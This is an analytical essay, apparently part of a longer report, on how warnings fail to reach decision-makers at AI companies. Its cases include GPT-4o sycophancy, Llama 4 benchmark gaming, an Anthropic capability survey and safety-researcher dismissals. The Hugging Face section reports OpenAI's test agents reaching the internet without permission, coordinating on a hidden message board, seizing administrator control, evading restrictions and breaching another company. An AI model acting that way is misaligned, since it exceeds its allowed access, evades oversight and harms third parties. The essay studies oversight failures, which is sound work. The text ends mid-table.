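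OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on those impressions. It launched the update because the users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The company doesn't say how many testers had doubts or who made the decision, but the testers' warning did reach whoever made it.

The warning probably carried less weight than the numbers partly because it was vague. Nobody could learn from "slightly off" how bad the fault was, what caused it or how to fix it, so the warning broke the unspoken rule about solid data that Detert and Edmondson described. Such doubts also had no formal power in the review process. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had no sycophancy test that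 a model had to pass before release.

The good test results also deserved less weight than they got. OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test then measured users' reactions partly by the same ratings. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test, so the test was a poor check on that part of the training.

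Suppose that one update in ten has a personality fault that the numerical tests can't detect, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will feel uneasy about 6 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 25% chance of being faulty. Good test results don't change that chance, because faulty and sound updates pass equally often. Although the testers would be wrong three times out of four, the company should still wait if a bad launch would harm it more than four times as much as a delay that exposed the fault.

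OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, based on impressions even when the A/B tests looked good. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept that promise, because the public may never learn of an update it holds back.

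### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists several things the company's staff had noticed before then.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
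|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal software service failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and cancelled the agents' passwords |
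| 7 July | No new warning | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were probably behind the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July |

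The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI knew in late May, though it would be more exact to say that one team knew. The on-call responders knew about the message board by 27 June. But when OpenAI dealt with the failed service about a week later, the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The information therefore stopped somewhere between the people who handled alerts and the leaders in charge of that work, who were probably not far above them. We can't tell from the quoted phrase what the chief executive knew.

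A competent responder could reasonably have let the June test run, because suspicious network traffic during a test of hacking ability can look like the test working as intended. In July the responders treated the failure as a security problem, and by that standard they did well. They found the weaknesses, closed them and reported one to the software's supplier within two days. Finding out why the agents were talking to one another was more a job for the researchers who study models' behaviour. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

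The account of these weeks comes mainly from OpenAI. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

It's hard to say whether acting sooner would have prevented the breach. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a weaker claim than The Next Web's headline. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent odd files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, and he thinks catching this could have prevented the attack.

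The July attack used a weakness that OpenAI didn't know about, so closing the known ones sooner wouldn't have been enough. But a halt in May might have kept the model that did most of the damage from learning to get around its restrictions. That model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that some agents had earned rewards in training for getting around their restrictions.

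*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a *New York Times* investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports that a more general warning did reach top executives. Months before the breach, two employees emailed them to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The fuller text in DT Next, published under the same title, adds that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The reporters saw the emails, so the warning is well documented, but it was about monitoring in general and doesn't show that the executives knew what the agents were doing in May or June.

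OpenAI is now writing rules for passing such signals on. They will:

- list behaviours that staff must escalate, such as agents getting round restrictions or coordinating without permission, with a set response for each level of severity
- cover warnings from employees as well as from automatic monitors
- name the teams that must take part, including both safety and security staff
- settle who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

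The first rule would have applied to the June alert, because unauthorised coordination between agents would have been escalated whether or not the person on call was worried. The last rule would have mattered on 7 July. OpenAI is also working on a system that stops a test automatically if nobody answers an alert within a short time. That system addresses a different failure, because somebody did answer the June alert. Slow monitoring wasn't the main problem either, because staff had looked into an alert two weeks before the breach.

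### Scores that no single model earned

In these two cases, people gave a warning too little weight. At Meta, the problem seems to have been misleading good news. Meta released Llama 4, its main language model, in April 2025, and critics soon accused the company of gaming benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation* recalls. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

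Reporting only the best version's score on each test is misleading. Suppose a developer runs three versions of a model on three tests, and each version scores 80 on a different test and 60 on the other two, for an average of about 67. The developer can then publish three genuine scores of 80, even though no version earns all three.

Before LeCun's interview, Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta had attributed outsiders' failure to reproduce the results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Those differences could explain why other people got lower scores, but they don't address the claim that Meta used several versions. LeCun isn't a neutral witness, since he disliked Meta's focus on language models, had recently been put under a new boss, and was leaving to start his own company. But his account matches what critics had said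 at the launch.

LeCun also said that when the problem came out, Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the whole group that worked on generative AI. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14–15 billion and set up a new laboratory under the company's founder, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg's reaction suggests that the scores had misled him too, but he could have been just as angry about a public embarrassment. LeCun's remarks don't establish what Zuckerberg knew before the launch.

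If LeCun is right about the reaction, it may have made Zuckerberg's information worse in one respect. When a leader loses confidence in everyone involved, including anyone who objected to the scores, staff learn to avoid bad news as well as inflated results. It would have been much less damaging to ask before the launch for all the scores of the version the public would get.

### Five answers that became none

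Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company, a threshold it calls AI R&D-4. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its testing, explains that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, because the automated tests meant to rule out this ability were no longer useful. The model could pass most of them, and on one it made a program run 427 times faster with an experimental set-up, well beyond the test's threshold of 300.

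Sixteen survey participants considered whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five, several of whom had given answers elsewhere that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. In every case, the company writes, the person had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary, Anthropic reports that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into a replacement.

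It's reasonable to query an answer that makes no sense, but Anthropic queried only the answers on one side, which biases the result even if the conversations are neutral. Suppose that 4 of 16 people think replacement is likely, and that everyone has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people will say "likely": 3.2 of the 4 who believe it and 2.4 of the other 12. Correcting the mistakes only among those who said "likely" leaves 3.2. Checking everyone would give 4, because it would also find the people who said "unlikely" by mistake. This bias alone wouldn't turn five into zero, so most of Anthropic's five probably did misread the question or change their minds.

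In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR writes that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR argues that it would be more accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report accordingly.

METR objected more seriously to the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR also doubted that people can judge well how AI affects their own work, because it had found in its own experiments that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. It considered some other problems minor. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on whether the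 model needed stricter safeguards, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Employees might also feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than on a form, although METR had no reason to think this had happened.

Even at face value, none out of 16 is weak evidence. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had believed that the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about one time in twenty. The 16 people also work for the same company and use the same tools, so their answers probably amount to far fewer than 16 independent opinions.

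METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied largely on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That use came after the release, so it could not have informed Anthropic's decision to release the model. Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion from evidence that didn't justify it.

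Other critics took a similar view. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objected that the finding rested mainly on 16 people and on impressions rather than hard tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down.

Anthropic has a fair defence. It could still have released the model if the model had crossed the threshold, but it would have needed a level of security that it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. It said it would publish a report on those risks anyway, because it was unsure how close the model was to the threshold. It also disclosed the original split of eleven, three and two, without which outsiders could not have criticised the follow-up.

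### How far each signal got

| Signal | Furthest point that the evidence shows | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o felt slightly off | Those who decided on the launch | Favourable ratings from users outweighed it |
| Agents on the internet in May | One internal team | OpenAI gives no account of a decision to stop the activity |
| The alert of 27 June | On-call staff | They let the test continue |
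| Emails about weak monitoring | Top executives | The release schedule came first |
| Llama 4's uneven results | The team that ran the benchmarks | It reported different versions on different tests |
| Five unexpected answers at Anthropic | Those who ran the survey | They reclassified the answers after follow-up |

It would have taken a rule to move the June alert further up. Such a rule would not have helped with the doubts about GPT-4o or the emails about monitoring, which had already reached people with the power to act on them. Those people needed a reason to give the warnings more weight than a good test result or a release date.

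OpenAI and Anthropic each gave more weight to the evidence that favoured release. OpenAI trusted numbers over its testers' impressions, while Anthropic did the opposite with its employees' impressions. That's a reason for suspicion, but two cases can't establish a pattern, particularly because critics have less to write about when a company holds a model back.

These accounts show little sign of the mum effect, the fear of bringing bad news. The testers, the on-call staff and the people who wrote the emails all told somebody. But investigators can only reconstruct warnings that left a trace, and an engineer who decides not to mention a problem usually doesn't write that down.

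### False alarms leave no report

Hindsight also distorts these cases because developers don't publish technical reports about ignored alerts that came to nothing. If on-call staff at OpenAI had let 100 similar tests continue and 99 had ended harmlessly, their judgement in June would look quite normal to anyone who knew about all 100, but outsiders would hear only about the one that went wrong.

However, being right 99 times out of 100 may not be good enough. If each alert carries a 1% chance of a serious breach that stopping the test would prevent, staff should stop the test whenever a breach would do more than 100 times as much harm as the interruption. Stopping a test might set work back a day. The July breach led OpenAI to shut down a whole family of research models and rebuild part of its computer systems, and it harmed another company.

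The people involved also knew less than a reader of the full timeline does. Suppose that the chance of a serious breach was 1%, and that the May sighting, the June alert and the July failure were each three times as likely if a breach was coming. Someone who knew of only one signal should then have put the chance at about 3%, compared with about 21% for someone who knew of all three, if the signals were independent. They weren't fully independent because they came from related activity, so the right figure would be lower than 21%, but still well above 3%. The leaders who handled the July failure didn't know about the message board that linked it to the June alert.

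OpenAI could test its responders' judgement by recording every alert they let pass and what each one turned out to be. If almost all were harmless, it could defend the June decision as reasonable even though it went wrong. If several had preceded smaller escapes, the company would have good reason to stop tests sooner.

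## Can employees of AI developers disagree and be heard at the top?

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring reached them easily. Whether other employees send such emails depends partly on what happened to colleagues who spoke up before them. Until 2024, OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to keep quiet even after they left.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Vox then published company documents containing the threat and Altman's signature.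 Either he knew more than he said, or he signed the terms and nobody made sure he understood them.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI developers to:

- stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks
- let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
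- let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not punish staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already met most of the first request. The other requests are harder to meet, because staff can't always explain a risk to outsiders without describing the technology that causes it. OpenAI had also dismissed two safety researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. A similar dispute broke out in 2026.

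### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group examining the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead the team that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

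The newspaper's later investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, traces the dismissals to a suspected leak. On 1 September, the technology site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. All three researchers had helped write a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that lets people check what it is doing.

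OpenAI's security staff called in the three and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was the suspected recipient of a leak, but METR had also hired him to help with its investigation, so Korbak had to work with him. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

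The researchers set out their side in the Journal's interviews, in posts on X and in a joint letter.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
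| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

All three fired safety researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

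Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleges a pattern of misconduct involving several violations and does not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves open whether it objected to how Wang used it.

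### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, support open discussion with outside safety researchers, set clear rules on how staff may work with them, and keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. They said that OpenAI had improvised its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that they had followed the norms of the time.

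OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would stay "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They also said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable.

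The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or whether it did any harm. The researchers mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. The disappearing messages make these questions harder to settle, since neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what they contained.

Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked for answers by 13 November. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had left out the employees' emails about weak monitoring.

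### Was it retaliation?

The timing of the dismissals makes OpenAI's critics suspicious. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and on 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside auditing. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, point out that OpenAI dismissed the three two days later, and argue that it had promised to share information with evaluators and then punished people for allegedly doing so. But a company can, without contradicting itself, agree to share some information and forbid employees to decide for themselves what else to share.

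Some evidence favours OpenAI. The three had criticised the company openly for some time without losing their jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had discussed his monitoring proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and the researchers understood that senior staff supported it. The investigation also started with a leak, which a company would want to trace regardless of the suspects' views on safety.

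Safety researchers are also more likely than other staff to break rules about talking to outsiders, because their work involves doing so. A company that enforced these rules regardless of anyone's opinions would still dismiss a disproportionate number of safety researchers. The dismissal of three safety researchers therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI was punishing its critics.

It would help to know how OpenAI treats other staff who do the same things. If a recruiter or a sales manager used disappearing messages with outsiders and got only a warning, the rule was probably a pretext, but if they were fired too, OpenAI's account is much more believable. OpenAI could publish this comparison without naming anyone. Even Balesni isn't sure of the motive. After the Journal's report, he wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep",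 according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### Staff may fall silent either way

Other employees have to decide what to do before anyone establishes why OpenAI dismissed the three. Suppose a researcher there used to think talking to an outside evaluator carried a 1% risk of losing her job. She now thinks there is a 20% chance that the company dismissed them for their views, in which case her own risk would be 10%. Otherwise, it would still be 1%. Her estimate of the overall risk is now 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. It has almost tripled, even though she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth.

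Unclear rules make this worse. If she believes OpenAI's account but can't tell which conversations broke the rules, she might raise the 1% to 3%, which would bring her overall risk to 4.4%. Clear rules would remove that increase but would not reassure her about the company's motives.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but frightened staff are unlikely to confirm it publicly. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's current employees had not commented on the dismissals. They may be afraid, believe the company, or not want to discuss former colleagues.

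He also points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's recommendations whether or not it was sincere. In the earlier model of advice, the reply is cheap talk, so staff can learn little from it. They would learn more if OpenAI did something that a company hostile to criticism would avoid, such as promoting a prominent critic or publishing rules that let staff talk to auditors without a manager present.

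OpenAI's arrangements since then are more cautious. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other staff. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

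That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, which did a lot of damage in the board's dispute with Altman. But an employee with an awkward fact to report must now expect the company to learn about the conversation. The approved list is most likely to exclude people whose knowledge nobody anticipated, such as an engineer who noticed an odd message board while doing something else.

### What the law protects

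California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives some employees a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. The largest developers must have a process that lets staff responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents report anonymously. These staff can report violations of the law and activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

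Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and on what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

A report that reaches the directors this way bypasses the chain of managers described earlier. Many employees stay silent because they believe speaking up will change nothing, so the monthly updates matter too.

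The process could still be too slow or too narrow. A report filed just after one quarterly update could wait almost three months for the next, and the model might be in public use by then. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off couldn't have described a specific and substantial danger. Anonymity also offers little protection when only three people know the reported fact, since the report narrows down who wrote it.

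SB 53 forbids retaliation against these employees when they report such dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their own superiors or colleagues with authority to fix the problem. The list doesn't include outside safety organisations. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who knew of no law protecting disclosure to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he had no firm opinion on the dismissals.

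There are good reasons not to protect reports to private groups, since anyone can found a safety organisation and a design secret shared with one may reach a competitor. But an attorney general's office may not understand the evidence as well as METR would. As a compromise, the 2024 letter proposed an agreed process that would let employees report to a suitable independent organisation. Legislators could protect reports to a short list of such organisations without protecting disclosure to everyone.

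Bullock's point also doesn't settle whether the dismissals were legal. Korbak says he had warned people inside OpenAI for months, and SB 53 may protect such warnings even though it doesn't protect messages to METR. He would have to show that he reasonably believed there was a danger the law covers, and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

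California's attorney general now has more reason to listen to employees. In November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety. The court has not yet tested these claims, and the complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not its whistleblower protections.

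### What the companies promise

The companies' own rules on raising concerns are difficult to compare because some companies have published more of their rules than others. OpenAI released its policy, which includes a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

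The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it, and reports about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation against staff who report violations. It was written for a whole corporation, so it gives a DeepMind researcher little guidance on what to do about a model that worries her but breaks no rule.

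OpenAI published the most complete policy and then had the most public dispute, so a written policy isn't enough. A rule about auditors might matter more. The Journal reported that in October 2026 Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR's embedded staff, except in listed categories, including the design of its models. An employee there can check the list before speaking. Korbak might have found such a list useful, although it could also have ruled out some of the conversations about model design that Balesni thought necessary.

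### Signing together

Employees can also reduce their individual risk by speaking as a group. In July 2026, staff of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that progress. Wang, who says she coined the term "pacing", guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at such companies. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

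A company can fire three researchers much more easily than 394, whose loss would cripple it. OpenAI's staff used their numbers in 2023, when 95% of them signed the letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer. By September 2026 the idea of pacing had clearly reached the people at the top, since both Altman and Amodei had endorsed it.

It's less clear that the statement persuaded them. The two leaders spoke after the Hugging Face breach, METR's report on it, and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that companies might lose control of AI. Any of these could have persuaded them without the statement. The signatories also made it easy to agree by directing their request to governments and asking nothing of their employers. A chief executive who fears falling behind may welcome a slowdown that binds competitors too. A petition for OpenAI alone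 to delay its next model would better test whether leaders respond to dissent.

A petition also can't replace an individual warning. It shows leaders how many people share an opinion, though 394 signatures represent far fewer independent judgements. No one would have learned from a petition that agents were using an improvised message board in May.

Dissenters can also join the board. In September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the board of its nonprofit and the Safety and Security Committee, to which the dismissed researchers later wrote. He said that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). So at least one director was worried before their letter arrived, though he still depends on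 the staff to tell him about problems.

### How to tell whether a channel works

An AI company that receives no anonymous reports in a year may have no serious problems, or its staff may not trust the reporting process. To find out which, the company needs to estimate how many concerns staff have, whether or not they report them. It could have an outside firm ask staff confidentially whether they had seen a serious risk in the past year and whether they had reported it. If 50 people had seen one and 5 had reported it, the reporting process would be failing, however quickly the company dealt with those 5 reports.

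The company should also check what happens to the people who report. Suppose 10% of staff leave in a typical year, but 8 of the 40 people who raised concerns left within a year. That is twice the expected number, and chance alone would produce 8 or more departures only about 4% of the time. Some may have left because they disagreed with the company, not because anyone punished them, so an investigator would still have to ask why they left. If reports are anonymous, the company can't make this comparison itself, but an outside firm might be able to.

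The most important evidence is whether reports change decisions. The emails about weak monitoring reached their recipients but, by the employees' account, changed nothing. A useful record would show what leaders planned before each report, what they decided after it, and why. Leaders can have good reasons for rejecting a warning, so there is no correct rate of changed decisions. But if several years of reports had never delayed a launch or stopped a test, staff would be right to doubt that reporting was worth the risk.

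SB 53's quarterly updates already give directors some of the material for such a record. Directors could also test the channel by having someone submit a realistic but invented warning, then checking how long it takes to reach them and whether its content changed along the way.

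## Why do executives rate their companies' AI more highly than their staff do?

Staff at companies that use AI but don't develop it, like the insurer, seldom have a catastrophe to warn about, but they usually know more ordinary things, such as whether the AI assistant saves them time. In several surveys, executives were much more positive about the time saved than staff were. That might be because bad news doesn't reach executives, but the gap has other possible causes, and most of these surveys come from firms that sell AI services or software.

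### How large is the gap?

Section, an AI consulting firm, surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers in the US, UK and Canada in autumn 2025 and published the results in January 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday*. It asked how much time AI saved them each week. Futurism reports that 40% of non-managers said it saved them none, compared with 2% of executives. Among executives, 19% said it saved them more than 12 hours, compared with 2% of non-managers.

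Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 300 senior decision-makers and 700 workers in Australia about their employers. *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the decision-makers gave their organisations an average of 75.2 out of 100 for putting AI to work, while the workers gave 58.2. The gap was about 23 points at organisations with 1,000 or more employees and about 12 at smaller ones. Asana recruited the two groups separately, so the workers weren't rating the same companies as the executives, and nobody checked the ratings against what the companies had achieved.

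Executives already expected more from AI than workers did before the current tools existed. Fortune (2024) reported that in a British poll for Workday, another software company, business leaders thought AI could save them 4.4 hours a day, while workers thought it could save them 2.9.

In a better test, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), economists working with central banks surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 89% said AI had had no effect on their company's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees, who were more positive about those years than the executives were. The usual gap, with executives more positive than staff, appeared only in forecasts for the next three years,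 in which American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3% and employees expected 0.9%.

Executives therefore aren't more enthusiastic about AI on every question. The employees may have been guessing, since few people know their employer's sales per head, but if executives were generally too optimistic, they should have claimed greater past benefits from AI than they did.

Section's figures are also hard to reconcile with the central-bank survey. Over 40% of Section's executives said AI saved them more than eight hours a week, according to OODA Loop, but only 7% of the executives in the central-bank survey used it for more than five hours a week. An hour with AI can save several hours of work, but it would have to do so very reliably for both figures to be right. Section may have reached keener users, and SmarterX notes that it surveyed only companies with at least 1,000 employees.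 Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of groups like senior executives can attract many impostors. They didn't pay their executives, and in the US and UK they recruited them by telephone to confirm their jobs.

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, recounted on Dubach's blog, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason not to take either executives' or employees' answers at face value.

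### Executives' own work may suit AI better

The simplest explanation for Section's result is that executives really do save more time. Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Among those who used AI at least a few times a year, 21% of leaders said it had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of staff who didn't manage anyone. Kemp suggests in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that leaders have clearer uses for AI because they do more analysis, communication and planning.

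Leaders also seem to use AI more. By the second quarter of 2026, 51% of leaders and 26% of staff without management duties used it frequently, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*. Among regular users, the consultancy BCG (2026) found a fairly modest gap in time saved, with 60% of leaders and 42% of frontline office staff saving at least eight hours a week.

If only frequent users save eight hours, the two surveys together imply that about 31% of all leaders save that much (0.51 × 0.60), compared with about 11% of all other staff (0.26 × 0.42). Roughly two-thirds of that 20-point difference comes from leaders using AI more often, and a third from frequent users among leaders being more likely to save eight hours. This is only a rough estimate, because the two firms surveyed different people and defined regular use differently. Yotzov and colleagues, by contrast, found hardly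 any difference in use, with American executives averaging 1.7 hours a week and employees 1.8.

If executives do gain more from AI than their staff, they can overrate their companies' AI without anyone misleading them. Suppose the head of the insurer saves a day a week because AI drafts her memos and summarises her reading. She may assume it saves as much time for a claims handler, who spends the day on the phone with customers.

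### What filtered reports could explain

Executives don't need subordinates to tell them whether AI saves them time, so managers stopping or softening bad news can't explain the Section, Gallup or BCG figures. It could help explain Asana's, because those executives were rating whole organisations and had to rely partly on what other people told them.

The wider gap at large organisations is what we would expect if warnings get lost at each layer of management. Lagonsin also gives combined scores of 61.7 for the larger organisations and 64.9 for the smaller ones. If executives made up 30% of respondents in each group, as they did in the whole survey, the averages would be roughly these:

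| Size of organisation | Executives | Workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
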